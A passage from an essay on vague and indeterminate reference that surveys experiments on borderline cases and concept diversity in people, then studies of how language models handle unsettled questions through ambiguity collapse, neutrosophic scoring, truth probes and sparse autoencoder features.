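Serchuk and colleagues offered even more answers to choose from. They told some of their 350 students that a woman called Susan was somewhere between women who are clearly rich and women who clearly are not, and told the rest the same thing with "heavy" in place of "rich". One of the six possible answers, "true or false, but I don't know which", is what an epistemicist would say. These are the percentages for the two groups combined, with "rich" standing for either word.

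| Statement | True | False | Neither | Partly each | Both | Don't know which |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan is rich | 8 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 9 | 12 |
| Susan is rich or she is not | 32 | 39 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Susan is rich and she is not | 19 | 56 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Only 12% gave the epistemicist's answer to the simple statement. Far fewer people accepted the contradiction than in the line-up experiment, possibly because they read a description instead of looking at a man, or because they had more answers to choose from.

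The middle row is awkward for both main views, since epistemicists and supervaluationists agree that "Susan is rich or she is not" is true. Keefe has suggested that people hear such sentences as "she is definitely rich or definitely not rich", which is false of a borderline case. Serchuk and colleagues tested whether people generally confuse "rich" with "definitely rich" and found that they mostly don't. While 73% called "Susan is definitely rich" false, only 20% said the same of "Susan is rich" (again combining the two words). People might still add an unspoken "definitely" when they hear "or", which the experiment did not test. Until someone tests this, it is risky to treat these answers as evidence for or against a theory of truth.

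### An animal with two possible referents

"Tall" and "rich" have many candidate referents that differ only slightly. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, studied a word with two very different interpretations. They told people that early biologists had described the "catoblepas", a bull-like animal with a drooping head, scales on its back and poisonous breath. No such animal ever lived, but the biologists had misunderstood the wildebeest they saw. Catoblepas never existed if the word refers to whatever fits the description, but they are wildebeest if it refers to the animals the biologists saw.

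Devitt and Porter expected the second answer to be more common. They first asked 80 people what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas, and set aside 27 unclear replies. Of the other 53, 30 implied that catoblepas existed and 23 implied that they did not.

They then asked new participants to judge one statement each. In one group of 38 people, 89% agreed that catoblepas were real animals that had been falsely described. In another group of 40, 82.5% agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. Average confidence was about 8.3 out of 10 in both groups. Finally, 62 people judged both statements, one after the other, and half contradicted themselves, nearly always by calling both true.

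People who thought the answer was unknown should have been less confident, and people who thought it was unsettled should have said that it depends on what the word means. Most of these participants apparently did neither. They interpreted whichever statement they saw in a way that made it true, without noticing that they had made a choice. True-or-false questions encourage this, but in a study that Devitt and Porter discuss, only 17% of people answered "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" when they were allowed to.

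Devitt and Porter consider a theory that would make the reference of such words indeterminate. On this theory, a word's reference depends partly on the descriptions speakers associate with it and partly on its causal history. Usually these agree, but when they conflict, there may be no fact about what the word refers to. The even split in the first experiment fits this theory, but it doesn't show that the candidate referents fit equally well. Half of the participants may have been wrong, and one candidate could fit better because of its naturalness or causal history, whatever the participants answered.

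Devitt and Porter also decided that their own test was faulty. The participants had never used "catoblepas" before, so their answers showed what they took the experimenters to mean by it, and only indirectly how ordinary words for animals work. They recommend using familiar words and realistic stories. They are more impressed by an experiment by Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) about a fish that scientists had made by genetically modifying salmon. People were less willing to call it a salmon in a scientific context than in a legal one, which recalls the dispute over whale oil. But a word that applies differently in different contexts might have two established meanings, which would make it ambiguous rather than tied.

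### How many concepts of a penguin?

People may fail to notice unsettled questions because they assume that everyone else understands words as they do. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much concepts vary from person to person and how much people think they vary. The study recruited 1,799 people online and gave each of them one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. Each person made 36 comparisons, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and later repeated them all.

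People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering at random. But two randomly chosen people agreed only about half the time. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to group people with similar patterns of answers, allowing for inconsistent answers. They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. They then estimated how many groups their sample had missed, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions in the population. A second experiment, which asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features, found similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

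These versions of a concept are not candidate referents. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still apply "penguin" to the same birds. Reference would be in doubt only if their differences affected which things they called penguins, and the experiment did not test that.

The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. The typical guess was about two-thirds, even when almost nobody agreed. It rose only when actual agreement was above about 80%. Someone who expects others to agree has little reason to ask what others mean. The people who label a reporter's training data probably expect agreement too, so they are unlikely to point out which questions are ties.

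### Models that choose without saying so

Language models may pass over unsettled questions too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for what happens when a large language model (LLM) settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what to mean. In 2023, for instance, a school district in Iowa had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the whole catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. This in effect left ChatGPT to decide how explicit a passage must be to count as depicting a sex act.

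Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the risks into three levels. People may lose the chance to think through what they want a term to mean. The answers they get may leave out reasonable alternatives, or give a plain "yes" or "no" to a borderline case. And if many people rely on a few models, one interpretation may become standard and displace the others. If a term's reference depends on how people use it, a model that gives millions of people the same interpretation could change their usage so that one of several equally good referents becomes the correct one.

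People and institutions also settle the meaning of contested terms, and a model often has to pick an interpretation to be useful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this, but think models differ from people and institutions in the scale at which they do it and in how readily users treat their answers as final. A court's interpretation also has identifiable authors and can be appealed, whereas a chatbot's user may not know that the term had more than one possible interpretation.

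They define ambiguity collapse and collect examples of it, but do not measure how often it happens. Their definition assumes that some terms really have several legitimate interpretations. An epistemicist who thinks such a term has one hidden referent would say that the model made an unsupported guess. On either view, the model's answer is misleading because it gives no sign that another answer was available.

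A model that gives one interpretation might still represent several internally, or represent the question as open. To find out, researchers have to compare how models handle unsettled questions with how they handle unknown ones.

### Telling "unsettled" from "unknown"

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache make this comparison directly in *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026). They use neutrosophic logic, which gives a statement separate scores from 0 to 1 for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, and doesn't require the scores to add up to 1. They asked four OpenAI models that were old by 2026, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, to score five statements, and repeated each request five times.

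The example of ignorance, "The number of stars in the universe is even", had an average indeterminacy score of 0.865. The example of vagueness, that John is 1.75 metres tall and therefore tall, scored only 0.345. The models seem able to tell ignorance from vagueness.

The method doesn't support that conclusion. The prompt defined indeterminacy as the degree to which a statement's truth value is "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain", so a high score could mean either unknown or undetermined, which the comparison is supposed to separate. The comparison also used only one statement of each kind. The statement about John contains an inference as well as a vague word, and many people would call a man of 1.75 metres fairly tall or not tall without much hesitation. A different height might have produced a different score, and repeating the same request cannot rule that out.

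The scores also depended on the format. When Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache told the models to make the three numbers add up to 1, the difference in indeterminacy between the two statements fell from 0.52 to about 0.18.

Their main result is that the three scores added up to more than 1 in 66% of the unconstrained answers. They treat this as a sign that the models recognise conflicts that probabilities hide, and note that it is higher than the 50% they would expect from random scores. The correct figure for random scores is about 83%, because three independent scores that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1 five-sixths of the time. The models therefore went over 1 less often than random scores would.

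A better test would use matched pairs, such as Dorr's two questions about a glass. Researchers could tell a model the exact level and ask whether the glass is "pretty full", then give it only a rough level and ask whether the glass is at least 65% full. A more precise measurement would answer only the second question. Researchers could then ask, in both cases, whether looking at the glass more closely would help. A model that answered "yes" both times would be treating an unsettled question as an unknown one.

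Other researchers look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activity. Most truth probes sort statements into true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third category for statements that are neither, and finds a signal for these statements in several models that differs from the signals for truth and falsity.

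Their third category contains statements about invented things, such as made-up places. A model has no information about an invented town, but the question of whether a town is in a certain country isn't vague. The probe may therefore be detecting unfamiliar names or missing knowledge. To detect unsettled questions specifically, it would need separate categories for "unknown" and "unsettled", with equally familiar words in both. Even a successful probe would show only that the model distinguishes the two kinds of question, and an epistemicist could say that the model had learned which questions people can never answer.

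### When one concept matches several features

Researchers might also look for a term's candidate referents inside a model, using a sparse autoencoder. This breaks the model's internal activity into many simpler components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to identify what each feature represents. Sometimes a small autoencoder has one feature where a larger one has several.

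Suppose a small autoencoder finds a feature in the predictor that is active whenever the vault contains the same diamond as before, and a larger autoencoder splits that feature into two. One is active when the stone has existed without interruption, and the other when it has the same atoms in the same arrangement. In ordinary cases both are active, but when the machine rebuilds the diamond, only the second is. This would be good evidence that the predictor represents both candidates. A reporter could then use each feature to answer a separate question. Asking for these separate answers is the most useful of the five requests the owner could make.

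Finding that a concept matches several features in a model would not show that the candidate referents are tied. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) finds that features in one autoencoder often break down into further features. For example, a feature for Einstein might divide into features for scientists, Germany and fame. The number of features a concept matches therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder a researcher chooses, which has no effect on how many referents "same diamond" could have.

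A model can also have two features for a term when only one matches a good candidate for what the term refers to. The predictor might have one feature for a diamond being in the vault and another for a diamond appearing on camera, but the footage is not a good candidate for the referent of "the diamond is in the vault", so there is no tie.

Finding a single feature would not rule out a tie either. A model trained only on physics written before relativity might have one feature for "mass", because nothing in its training data separated proper mass from relativistic mass. To establish a tie, researchers would have to compare each candidate with the way people use the term, and with whatever else determines what it refers to. They can use the features to help choose which candidates to compare.
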